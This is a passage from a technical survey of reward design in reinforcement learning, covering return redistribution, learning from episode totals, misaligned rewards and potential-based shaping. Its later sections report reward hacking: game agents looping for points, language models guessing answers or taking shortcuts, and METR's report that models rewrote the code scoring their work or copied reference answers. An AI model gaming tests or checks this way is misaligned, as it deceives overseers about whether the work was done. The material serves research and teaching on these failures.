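Each action earns a reward equal to the change in predicted return that follows it, so an action that lowers the prediction earns a negative reward. These rewards sum to the last prediction minus the one made before the episode began. The method adds the starting prediction to the first reward and any remaining prediction error to the final reward, so the total equals the original return. Spreading a return over an episode in this way is called return redistribution.

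For the coin-tossing agent under rule 3, the starting prediction is about 1. The prediction rises by 1 after each right door and falls by 1 after a wrong one. An agent that fails in room 8 therefore receives +1 for each of the first seven doors and −1 for the eighth. Adding these to the starting 1 gives 7. Each reward equals the advantage of the door chosen, so the −1 immediately identifies the eighth door as the mistake.

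The right redistribution changes as the agent improves. For an agent that always picks the correct door, the prediction is 20 from the start, so further correct choices earn nothing. A mistake in room 8 would lower the prediction to 7 and receive a reward of −13. RUDDER therefore keeps training the predictor alongside the policy.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues explain the gain with the example of a watch repairer deciding whether repairing a certain brand is profitable. The sale price is known, but the delivery cost comes later and depends both on the packing the brand requires and on unrelated things such as the weather. Averaging total costs over many repairs would eventually cancel out the weather's effect. A predictor that has learned to recognise bad weather instead assigns the extra cost to the step where the weather appears, so it no longer adds noise to the estimated value of the repair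 decision.

RUDDER's theory assumes no discounting and a reward that arrives only at the end. Any redistribution that preserves the return of every episode also preserves the best policies, even if the predictor is poor. With perfect predictions, the expected future reward is zero after every action. The agent can then rank the actions in a state by their average immediate reward, without passing value back one step at a time or using the full return. This does not guarantee that the whole procedure finds the best policy, because the policy and the predictor change together and can settle on a worse solution. RUDDER resembles potential-based shaping, but it removes the delay instead of adding rewards on top of the delayed one.

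The predictor itself can assign credit to the wrong step. If the state contains a running score, the network can predict the return from the last state alone, and the actions that earned the score get no credit. RUDDER avoids this by giving the network mainly the differences between successive states. The network is an LSTM, a type that carries a memory through a sequence. Successive predictions from the same memory tend to have similar errors, which cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. A network without memory would make a new error at each step, so actions that had no effect would receive credit or blame. RUDDER also stores episodes with unexpected returns and trains on them more often.

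### How much redistribution helped

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three small artificial tasks, each designed to expose a weakness of another method. In the first, an agent on a grid can defuse a bomb and receive a reward of 1,000 at the end with probability 0.5, but every step towards the bomb brings a small penalty and every step away from it a small reward. In the second, a single choice at the start determines the expected return, and random later events add noise. In the third, only the first two of 20 moves matter. The correct pair loses 50 immediately and gains 150 at the end, while any other pair gains 50 immediately and nothing later.

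The experiments measured the median number of episodes, over 100 runs, that each method took to reach 90% of the best expected return. RUDDER needed fewer episodes than every alternative at every delay tested, and its lead over TD(λ) grew roughly exponentially with the delay. Its lead over whole-episode averaging also appeared to grow exponentially on the two tasks that included that method. However, TD(λ) was tested only at λ = 0.9, where credit fades quickly. The tasks were also small and built to expose the weaknesses of rival methods, so the results probably overstate RUDDER's advantage on other tasks.

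The results on 52 Atari video games are more modest. The experiment compared PPO with RUDDER added against the same version of PPO alone. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and PPO alone on 20. At the end of training, RUDDER scored higher on 29 games and PPO alone on 23. If each game were a coin toss, RUDDER would win at least 29 about a quarter of the time, so this count is weak evidence of a general improvement. The clearest gains came on four games chosen for their delayed rewards: Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest. In Bowling, where the original reward came only at the end, the redistributed reward went to the actions that steered the ball into the pins. This matches the theory, but each score is based on only three training runs.

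Training RUDDER's predictor takes time, which is wasted if the reward is not delayed. LSTMs also have difficulty with very long sequences, so on Atari, RUDDER cut episodes into pieces of 500 frames. Prediction errors can also create rewards for irrelevant actions.

### Simpler redistribution, and later work

*Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) proposes a much simpler method that needs no predictor. The reward for taking an action in a state is the average return of all past episodes in which the agent took that action in that state. The paper calls this average a guidance reward. In a small task, the agent keeps a list of returns for every action in every state. In a large one, it labels every step of an episode with that episode's return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and relies on the value network to average over similar steps.

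In effect, the method gives every action in an episode equal credit, and averaging across episodes separates useful actions from useless ones. On the 20 independent doors, a right door would receive 10.5 on average and a wrong door 9.5. The difference is correct, but the noise around it is the same as in the comparison of averages, so the agent still needs a number of attempts that grows with T. The method's advantage is that its reward is dense and doesn't need a second network, which might fail to train.

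Gangwani and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots that learn to move. On two of the tasks, a standard actor-critic method did steadily worse as they delayed the reward for longer. They then withheld all reward until the end of the episode. The standard method learned nothing useful, while the same method with guidance rewards learned faster than every alternative on every task, over five runs each. The alternatives included a later method related to RUDDER, from 2019, which used a Transformer (the network design behind language models) to divide the return among the steps, though its results were missing on three tasks. Gangwani and colleagues also found gains on a task in which several simulated rovers must reach a target together, which is difficult partly because the reward is sparse.

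Researchers have also tried to connect distant steps directly. Hindsight credit assignment (2019) trains a model to estimate how relevant an action was to a later outcome. Temporal value transport (2019) uses a memory with attention to link a present state to an earlier event, then adds the present value to that event's reward. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), a paper on assigning credit by retrieval, still uses RUDDER as a point of comparison. Its implementation, for a task with repair and transport steps, uses an LSTM with only 16 hidden units and rewards each step with the scaled change in predicted return. A later section covers related credit methods for language-model agents and the process reward models that score steps of reasoning.

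### What a total reveals in principle

The 21 equations suggest that total rewards may contain most of what an agent needs. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove a general result of this kind for learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes, which include the states and actions but only the total reward. Their method searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. It then uses that function to fill in the missing rewards and passes the records to any algorithm that needs a reward at each step.

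Errors in the fitted rewards could cancel out. If the reward is 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at another, the total is right whenever both steps occur, but wrong for a new policy that takes only one of them. The proof shows that this matters little if the data cover the states well. Suppose the records include two ways into a room and two ways out, in all four combinations. If all four totals are right, the error on each way in must cancel the error on each way out, so both ways in have the same error and both ways out have its opposite. The fitted rewards therefore still give the right total for any new policy that passes through the room. This assumes that the reward for leaving the room doesn't depend on how the agent entered it.

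For N recorded episodes, the error in the estimated return of a new policy is at most proportional to

T^(3/2) × √(C log(M/δ)/N)

where M is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient C is the largest factor by which the new policy takes any action in any state more often than the policy that produced the data. The result assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, that the episodes are independent, and that returns lie between 0 and 1. To choose a policy with this method, the learner needs good coverage for every policy it might choose, although a more cautious version needs it only for the best one.

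The form of C matters because it can be far smaller than the number earlier analyses of complete paths would have used. On the 20 independent doors, a policy that always picks the right door does so twice as often as the coin-tossing agent, so C = 2. The earlier analyses would have used 1,048,576, because the policy's complete sequence of doors appears in the data only once in that many episodes. In the original corridor, C is also 1,048,576, because the coin-tossing agent hardly ever takes the right door in room 20. Recorded step rewards would not help there either, since the data contain almost no information about that room.

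Jia and colleagues conclude that totals are no harder to learn from than step rewards "up to polynomial factors in horizon", but those factors can be large. Their bounds for one version of their method and for a comparable algorithm with step rewards differ by a factor of T³, which is 8,000 at T = 20. These are upper bounds, so the real difference may be much smaller.

Language models fit the theorem poorly if each token counts as an action. The state is then the entire text so far, so different texts never lead to the same state, and the argument about ways into and out of a state does not apply. As Jia and colleagues note, coverage of states becomes coverage of complete texts. If a model gives each of 500 tokens a probability of 0.9, it writes that exact text with probability 10⁻²³, so C is about 10²³ for a policy that always writes it. The theorem still holds but gives no useful guarantee.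 It could be more useful if many texts with the same meaning counted as one state.

### Advantages are safe to pay, action values are not

Jia and colleagues also study a common way to produce step rewards from final results. The trainer has a policy μ complete a partly finished episode many times, then averages the outcomes to estimate how good each action is under μ. The step reward can then be either the action value or the advantage.

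Paying the advantage is safe for any μ, however poor. On average, the advantage of an action is its immediate reward plus the change in the value under μ. Over an episode the changes cancel except at the two ends, so for every policy π,

expected sum of μ's advantages under π = return of π − return of μ

The last term does not depend on π, so the policy that collects the most advantage also has the highest return.

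Using the action value as the reward can fail in a two-step task. Suppose the first action earns nothing and leads to room B or room C. In room B, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0, while in room C, one earns 2/3 and the other 1/2. The best policy goes to B and earns 1. Suppose μ also goes to B, but picks the worse action in either room.

| Route | True return | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
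|---|---|---|---|
| Room B, better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Room C, better action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that receives action values goes to room C and loses a third of the possible return, because the action value counts the reward there twice, once when the agent heads to the room and again when it collects the reward. The advantage subtracts the credit the agent has already received.

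The same problem can affect guidance rewards. If a policy close to μ produced the past episodes, their average returns would be close to these action values and also favour room C. Gangwani and colleagues keep updating the averages, which can correct the mistake here. Once the agent has learned the better action in room B, new visits to B return 1 and raise the average for going there. They do not prove that the process converges in general.

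Advantages can be hard to estimate even if using them is safe in principle. If μ chooses doors by coin toss in the corridor with a reward only at the far end, the advantage of the right door in room 1 has the correct sign but is far too small to measure without millions of completed episodes. The approach also requires an environment that can restart from any state.

### When the agent gathers its own data

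An agent that explores can't rely on the coverage of a fixed data set. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show that it can still learn efficiently from totals in some environments. Their condition, coverability, requires that a single mixture of states and actions cover every policy under consideration reasonably well, though the agent doesn't have to know the mixture. The coverability coefficient, C_cov, plays the role of C but depends on the environment and the set of policies, not on the data the agent has collected.

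The algorithm keeps a set of possible reward functions and a set of possible value functions. It chooses the pair that promises the highest return while agreeing with the totals and with each other. It then follows the resulting policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, once for every h from 1 to T. Moving the switching point helps to show how much the steps on either side of it contribute. To come within ε of the best return, the algorithm needs roughly

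C_cov × d × T³/ε²

episodes, where d measures the size of the function sets. This is within a factor of about T of a comparable algorithm that sees every reward. The guarantee assumes that the sets contain the true reward and values, and that updating any candidate value function with any candidate reward gives a function that a third set contains. It counts episodes and not computing time, and the search for the best pair may be very slow. If actions have fixed effects, a simpler version needs only the set of value functions.

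Choosing the reward and the values together is essential. Suppose that there are two steps and that only the second choice matters. The agent considers two possible reward functions:

| | First step | Second step, action A | Second step, action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| False reward | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the agent takes action B, the total is 0.39 under either function. An agent that first fits a reward function to the totals may settle on the false one, which predicts only 0.38 for action A. It then keeps choosing B and never learns that A would give 0.40, so it loses 0.01 per episode indefinitely. RUDDER and similar methods also fit a model to the episodes the agent has seen, so they too depend on continued exploration.

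### A two-step problem where the total hides almost everything

Chen and colleagues also construct a problem in which totals are exponentially worse than step rewards, even though it has only two steps. Nature picks a secret direction v from a large set of directions in d dimensions, and the agent's first action is to pick a direction a from the same set. Let x measure how closely they agree, with x = 1 for a perfect match and at most 2/3 for any other direction in the set. The average rewards are

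first step: (1 + x + max(0, x − 2/3))/3

second step: (1 − x)/3

The second action has no effect. An agent that sees both rewards can find the secret direction in a number of episodes that grows roughly with d². Each reward depends on x, so even a poor guess provides information about the direction.

In the total, x and −x cancel, leaving 2/3 for every wrong direction and 7/9 for the right one. A wrong guess rules out one direction and reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has to try them one by one. The number of directions grows exponentially with d, and the construction allows about 640 million at d = 100. As in the combination lock, the agent gets no partial credit, but here the individual rewards contain it and adding them up removes it.

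This is consistent with the positive results, because the problem has poor coverage. Each first action leads to its own state, and no mixture can give each of the 640 million states more than a tiny share. C and C_cov are therefore about as large as the number of directions, and the upper bounds from both papers are exponential too. Step rewards avoid this problem because they depend on x in a simple way, so the agent can generalise from a few directions to all the others. Totals are therefore nearly as good as step rewards if the agent can cover the relevant states and actions. If it has to generalise across a space too large to cover, the step rewards may contain a pattern that their sum does not.

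A more recent lower bound appears to show that delay alone is enough to make early steps exponentially hard to judge. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies processes in which each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step. If a fraction c of a statistical measure of that difference remains after each step, the number of outcomes needed to judge a step k steps before the end grows as (1/c)ᵏ. In one of the paper's examples, c is 0.9 and a million outcomes are enough to judge steps at most about 110 before the end. At c = 0.7, the limit is 32.

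The theorem covers only tests that use the final outcome alone. An agent that also records the states in between can learn which states are valuable and then which actions lead to them. If the later steps are deterministic, they do not blur the effect of the early step, and the bound places no limit on detecting it. In the corridor, this is the case for an agent that already knows the other doors. Blurring also makes the early step less important. In the example with c = 0.9, an action taken 110 steps before the end changes the probability of success by at most 0.05 percentage points. The bound therefore limits the detection of small effects and does not show that an agent will miss an early action that decides the outcome.

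## Misaligned reward: when the signal points to other behaviour

Without discounting, the sparse and delayed rewards in the corridor still favour the right doors, so an agent with enough experience can learn the task. A misaligned reward favours other behaviour, and more experience may not help. Rule 4 gives a reward of 1 for reaching the far end and c for leaving by the wrong door in room 1. It can fail in two ways, depending on c.

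### A learning trap and a wrong optimum

Suppose c is 0.1. Reaching the far end earns ten times as much as leaving, so the best policy is unchanged. But an agent that chooses every later door by coin toss must still get 19 doors right after room 1. For that agent, taking the right door in room 1 has an expected reward of 2⁻¹⁹, or about 0.000002, while taking the wrong door earns 0.1, about 50,000 times as much.

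With one parameter per room, as before, an agent that follows the exact policy gradient with a step size of 1 lowers its chance of taking the right first door from 50% to 10% in about 130 updates, and to 1% in about 1,100. In that time it learns almost nothing about the other doors. It also enters room 2 less and less often, so it gets less of the practice that would make finishing worthwhile. The agent is in a learning trap, because the intended policy is the best one but learning leads away from it.

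If c is 2, the reward has a wrong optimum, because leaving earns more than finishing however skilled the agent is.

| Chance of the right door in each of rooms 2 to 20 | Value of the right door in room 1 | Better first door, c = 0.1 | Better first door, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.000002 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 80% | 0.014 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 90% | 0.14 | Right | Wrong |
| 99% | 0.83 | Right | Wrong |
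| 100% | 1 | Right | Wrong |

The learning trap disappears once the agent gets each later door right about 89% of the time, so a reverse curriculum or a good starting policy can remove it. Exploration also helps, since tabular Q-learning that explores forever eventually learns to reach the far end at c = 0.1. At c = 2, however, leaving is optimal, so the same algorithm eventually learns to leave. A good starting policy doesn't prevent this either. An agent that gets every door right 99% of the time usually finishes, but further training at c = 2 would teach it to stop.

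### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the half of each circle where it approached the goal and received no penalty on the other half. Circles of a certain radius are also very stable on a bicycle, which helped the agent stay upright.

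*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. The move into the goal earns 100 and every other move earns −1. Klassen then adds a bonus of 3 to each forward move except the one into the goal. Those forward moves now earn 2 and a move back still earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1 each time. Without discounting or a time limit, an agent can earn more by repeating this loop forever than by reaching the goal. Potential-based shaping, covered in the next section, would also subtract 3 from each move back, so every loop would lose 2.

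The type of failure depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.999, looping for ever has a return of about 500 and finishing a little over 100, so looping is the optimal policy. At γ = 0.99, looping has a return of only about 50, so finishing is optimal, but an agent that discovers the loop before the goal may still get stuck in it.

The same reward rule can also be safe in one environment and unsafe in another. Rule 2 gives a reward of 1 for each right door, which works in the original corridor because a wrong door ends the episode. If a wrong door instead leads back one room, an agent can go back and forth between two rooms and earn 1 every two steps. After 40 steps it has earned as much as an agent that walked straight to the far end, and it can keep earning more.

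OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course and does not directly reward progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect racing.

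According to OpenAI, the targets were part of the game's own scoring, although DeepMind (2020) describes them as a shaping reward. If OpenAI's account is right, nobody had added anything to guide the agent, and the mistake was to treat an existing score as a measure of racing. Circling earned more than completing the course normally, so this was a wrong optimum, and a better learner would probably just have circled more efficiently.

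### When one reward can stand in for another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study when training on a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one, could make behaviour worse. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

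and unhackable otherwise. Ties are harmless. An unhackable proxy may treat two policies as equal when the true reward separates them, but it never reverses their order.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which set of rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot would clean the attic rather than the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner together. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be hackable or unhackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms. If the kitchen is worth 3, it does, because the robot would choose the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over the kitchen alone.

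Even the safe proxies fail once the robot can act at random. For example, under the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1 but a proxy reward of 0, while cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, has a true value of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens almost always. When all stochastic policies are possible, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. The reason is that expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state:

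J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Each policy is then a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function has a direction in which the return rises fastest. If the two directions differ at all, some small moves raise one return and lower the other. Any set of policies that leaves room for small moves in every direction therefore contains a reversal. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not avoid the problem, since both sets leave such room.

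For any finite set of policies, the paper proves that some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line.

Rule 4 with c = 0.1 illustrates both results. A deterministic agent either finishes, leaves from room 1 or leaves from a later room. The true returns are 1, 0 and 0, and rule 4 gives 1, 0.1 and 0, so it doesn't reverse the order of any pair. But an agent that takes the right first door and then chooses at random has a small chance of finishing, so its true expected return is higher than that of an agent that leaves at once, yet it earns far less under rule 4. The definition therefore counts a learning trap as hackable once random policies are allowed, and a wrong optimum as hackable even among deterministic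 policies.

A hackable proxy will not necessarily cause problems. The definition counts every reversal, however small and however unlikely the agent is to encounter it, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call it "arguably too strict". They point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue that.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gets each door right 99% of the time. Rule 4 then correlates with the true reward at both values of c, because most of the reward this policy earns comes from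 finishing. Rule 4 is hackable at c = 2, where the policy that maximises it never finishes, but not at c = 0.1. This definition covers wrong optima but not learning traps, which seems reasonable when training starts from a competent policy.

### More capable agents, lower true reward

If a reward has the wrong optimum, agents should do worse at the real task as they get better at earning the reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this with nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, the video game Riverraid, and insulin treatment for diabetes. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward, mainly while increasing the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

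| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward in larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Did not fall |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Fell abruptly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Did not fall |
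| Epidemic | No political cost | Fell abruptly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Did not fall |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Did not fall |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Fell without an abrupt change |

The true reward fell in five cases, and in four of them it dropped suddenly as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to join a motorway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. Suppose ten cars travel at 20 metres per second if the eleventh stays put, and all eleven travel at 17 if it merges. The average speed is 18.2 if the car stops and 17 if it merges, so stopping earns a higher proxy reward even though the car never joins the motorway.

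The epidemic agent behaved more subtly. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But the proxy left out the political damage from imposing restrictions when the public could see few signs of infection.

A high correlation between proxy and true reward did not prevent these failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 episodes per agent and found it positive in most cases, including some where the true reward fell. The correlation reflects only the agent's current behaviour, and further training can lead to behaviour where the two rewards diverge. The Riverraid proxy with too little weight on smooth movement showed no failure when network size was varied, but when an agent was trained on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

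Five failures out of nine doesn't show how often ordinary rewards fail, because the researchers built the proxies to be faulty. A larger network is also not always a more capable agent, though longer training, finer control and better observations gave broadly similar results. Whether the insulin case is a failure depends on whose goals count as the true ones. The larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin, and the researchers scored this as worse because it cost more. The paper prices an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. A patient with good insurance might well prefer the treatment that the researchers counted as a failure.

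Sudden changes are hard to catch by watching a trend. Pan and colleagues tried to detect them by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Every detector they report did only slightly better than chance, or worse than chance, on at least one task.

### Final-answer checks that pay for guessing

Sparse rewards can also be misaligned. For example, a reward that depends only on a language model's final answer doesn't measure the reasoning behind it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such rewards encourage models to guess answers and make up the reasoning.

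Suppose a question has four possible answers and the model derives the right one in 10% of its attempts. The average reward is 0.25 for guessing and 0.1 for deriving. GRPO gives a correct guess the same advantage as a correct derivation in the same group, so training makes the guess more likely too. This is a learning trap, because deriving becomes the better choice once the model succeeds at it more than 25% of the time.

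*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eleven models took shortcuts when solving problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A solution counted as a shortcut if it used guessing, a search or an unsupported formula in place of the step the problem was meant to test. A panel of language models flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Among answers marked correct, the share with shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1.

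These rates are approximate because, compared with experts' labels, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms, but at those error rates, the figures are lower bounds only when more than about 30% of solutions contain shortcuts.

The definition is also debatable. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer is correct, and many mathematicians would accept it.

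A second experiment gives better evidence that shortcuts inflate scores. Ren and colleagues told three of the stronger models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline problems. Under the strictest instructions, the models declined 22.5% of the problems and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost score had therefore come from shortcuts, and the models did not make up for it by solving more problems without them.

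The study graded finished answers without training any models, so it shows what a final-answer check would reward but not how training with that check would change a model's behaviour. Newer GPT and Gemini models took fewer shortcuts than their predecessors, which suggests that current training doesn't simply make guessing more common.

Programming tests can fail more seriously, because a model may be able to access the test itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that recent models had modified the code that tested or scored their work on software and AI research tasks. Some searched the task files for a precomputed reference answer and returned it without solving the problem. Wang and colleagues class rewriting tests as a separate kind of reward hacking, in which the model changes how its work is checked.

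A shortcut like rewriting the tests can work every time, unlike a guess. An honest programmer who passes 90% of the tests earns 0.9 on average, while one who can always rewrite them earns 1. Even a perfect honest programmer could only match that, so cheating is always among the best policies under this reward. METR's report covers models working on tasks, so it does not establish which training reward led to this behaviour.

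### Why density cuts both ways

A dense reward gives an agent more guidance, but it also gives the designer more chances to make a mistake. Rule 1 gives a single reward at the far end, while rule 2 requires the designer to identify the right door in each of 20 rooms. If the designer has a 2% chance of a mistake in each room, there is a 33% chance of at least one. Using a trained model to score each step instead doesn't remove the risk, because an agent can exploit that model's mistakes too.

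Frequent rewards also shape behaviour sooner, so a flawed dense reward can quickly teach the wrong behaviour. A designer who watches the agent may then see the fault early, whereas a flaw in a final check can stay hidden until the agent is capable enough to find it.

The greatest danger is a reward that the agent can collect repeatedly. Reaching the goal usually ends the episode, so the agent earns that reward only once. If the goal gives a reward of 1 and the agent can instead earn a small bonus b at each of the episode's T steps, avoiding the goal earns bT in total. Finishing is therefore sure to be better only if b is below 1/T. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the bonus has to be less than 0.001, which may be too small to guide an agent whose estimates are noisy.

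## Potential-based shaping: per-step reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

An agent can collect an ordinary progress bonus repeatedly by stepping back and making the same progress again. Charging it for every step back removes the profit. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), whose paper Klassen presents, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which usually reflects how close the state is to the goal. For each move from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward on top of the task's own:

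F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, the shaping reward is the change in potential. The designer can choose any potential without changing the best policy, provided that it is zero wherever an episode ends. *Reward Shaping* (2023), a set of course notes, traces a similar result to Porteus in 1975.

### Why the extra reward cancels

Suppose an agent moves from s₀ to s₃ in three steps. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

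[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Over N steps, this telescoping sum equals γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, the first term approaches zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

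Shaping therefore changes the return from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The same argument works from any later state, so for every policy

shaped Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

shaped V(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping subtracts the same number from every action value in a given state, so the best action and the advantages don't change. The ranking of policies also stays the same. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return with shaping falls 0.1 short without it, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

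The cancellation also prevents an agent from increasing its total shaping reward by going in loops. Without discounting, the shaping rewards around any loop add up to zero. With discounting, a loop of L steps that starts and ends in s gives a shaping reward of (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive if Φ(s) is negative, but the loop also delays all later rewards. For example, if γ = 0.99 and Φ(s) = −1, an agent that goes straight on collects shaping rewards worth 1 in total. An agent that first takes a six-step loop collects about 0.06 from the loop and about 0.94 afterwards, which adds up to the same total.

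### In what sense no other form is safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For every shaping reward that is not potential-based, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy (Parr, 2024, *Shaping*, lecture slides). A designer who knows nothing more about the environment therefore can't be sure that such a reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

Rewards that aren't potential-based can still be safe in some environments. For example, a bonus for each right door is safe in the original corridor but not in the version where a wrong door leads back one room. A designer who knows the environment therefore has more rewards to choose from. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

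Small departures from the rule can change the best policy. Parr notes that practitioners sometimes leave out the discount and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent is in a state with a potential of 10, next to a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Under the correct rule, waiting gives −0.1 per step, for a discounted total of −10 if the agent waits for ever, and entering the goal gives 1 − 10 = −9. Finishing is better by 1, as it is without shaping. If the shaping reward leaves out the discount, waiting gives 0 and finishing still gives −9, so the best policy is to wait for ever.

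### The ideal potential and the first experiments

The best potential is the optimal value of each state, V*(s). The shaped value under the best policy is then zero everywhere, and the average reward for an action, including the shaping, is its advantage under that policy. The best action in any state has an average reward of zero and every worse action has a lower one, so the agent can choose correctly by looking one step ahead. In the corridor without discounting, the optimal value is 1 in every room. With that potential, the agent immediately receives a reward of 0 for a right door and -1 for a wrong door.

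A designer who knew the optimal values would have no need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Ng, Harada and Russell tested this in a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Every step cost 1, and there was no discounting. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction, so an agent heading for the goal made about 0.8 squares of progress per step. They therefore estimated the value of a square as

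Φ₀(s) = −(number of squares to the goal, along rows and columns)/0.8

and tried both Φ₀ and half of it as potentials. Away from the edges, the average rewards for a single attempted move are as follows.

| Potential | Move towards the goal | Move away from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| ½Φ₀ | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Φ₀ | 0 | −2 |

Without shaping, the immediate reward is the same for a move in any direction. Φ₀ makes that reward higher for good moves than for bad ones, and the average reward for a good move is zero, as it would be under the ideal potential. Both versions of the potential sped up learning, including the one whose values were off by half.

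In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, which counted as the fifth subgoal. The state recorded which flags the agent held, since a potential can depend only on the state. With n subgoals done, the potential was −(5 − n − 0.5)t/5, where t is a rough estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The 0.5 reflects the assumption that the agent is on average halfway to its next subgoal. Collecting each flag raised the potential by t/5. The experiment also included a more carefully tuned estimate. Shaping helped in this grid too.

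These grids were favourable cases. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) points out that they had no walls, so the distance along rows and columns was also the length of the shortest path.

### Which learners gain in the corridor

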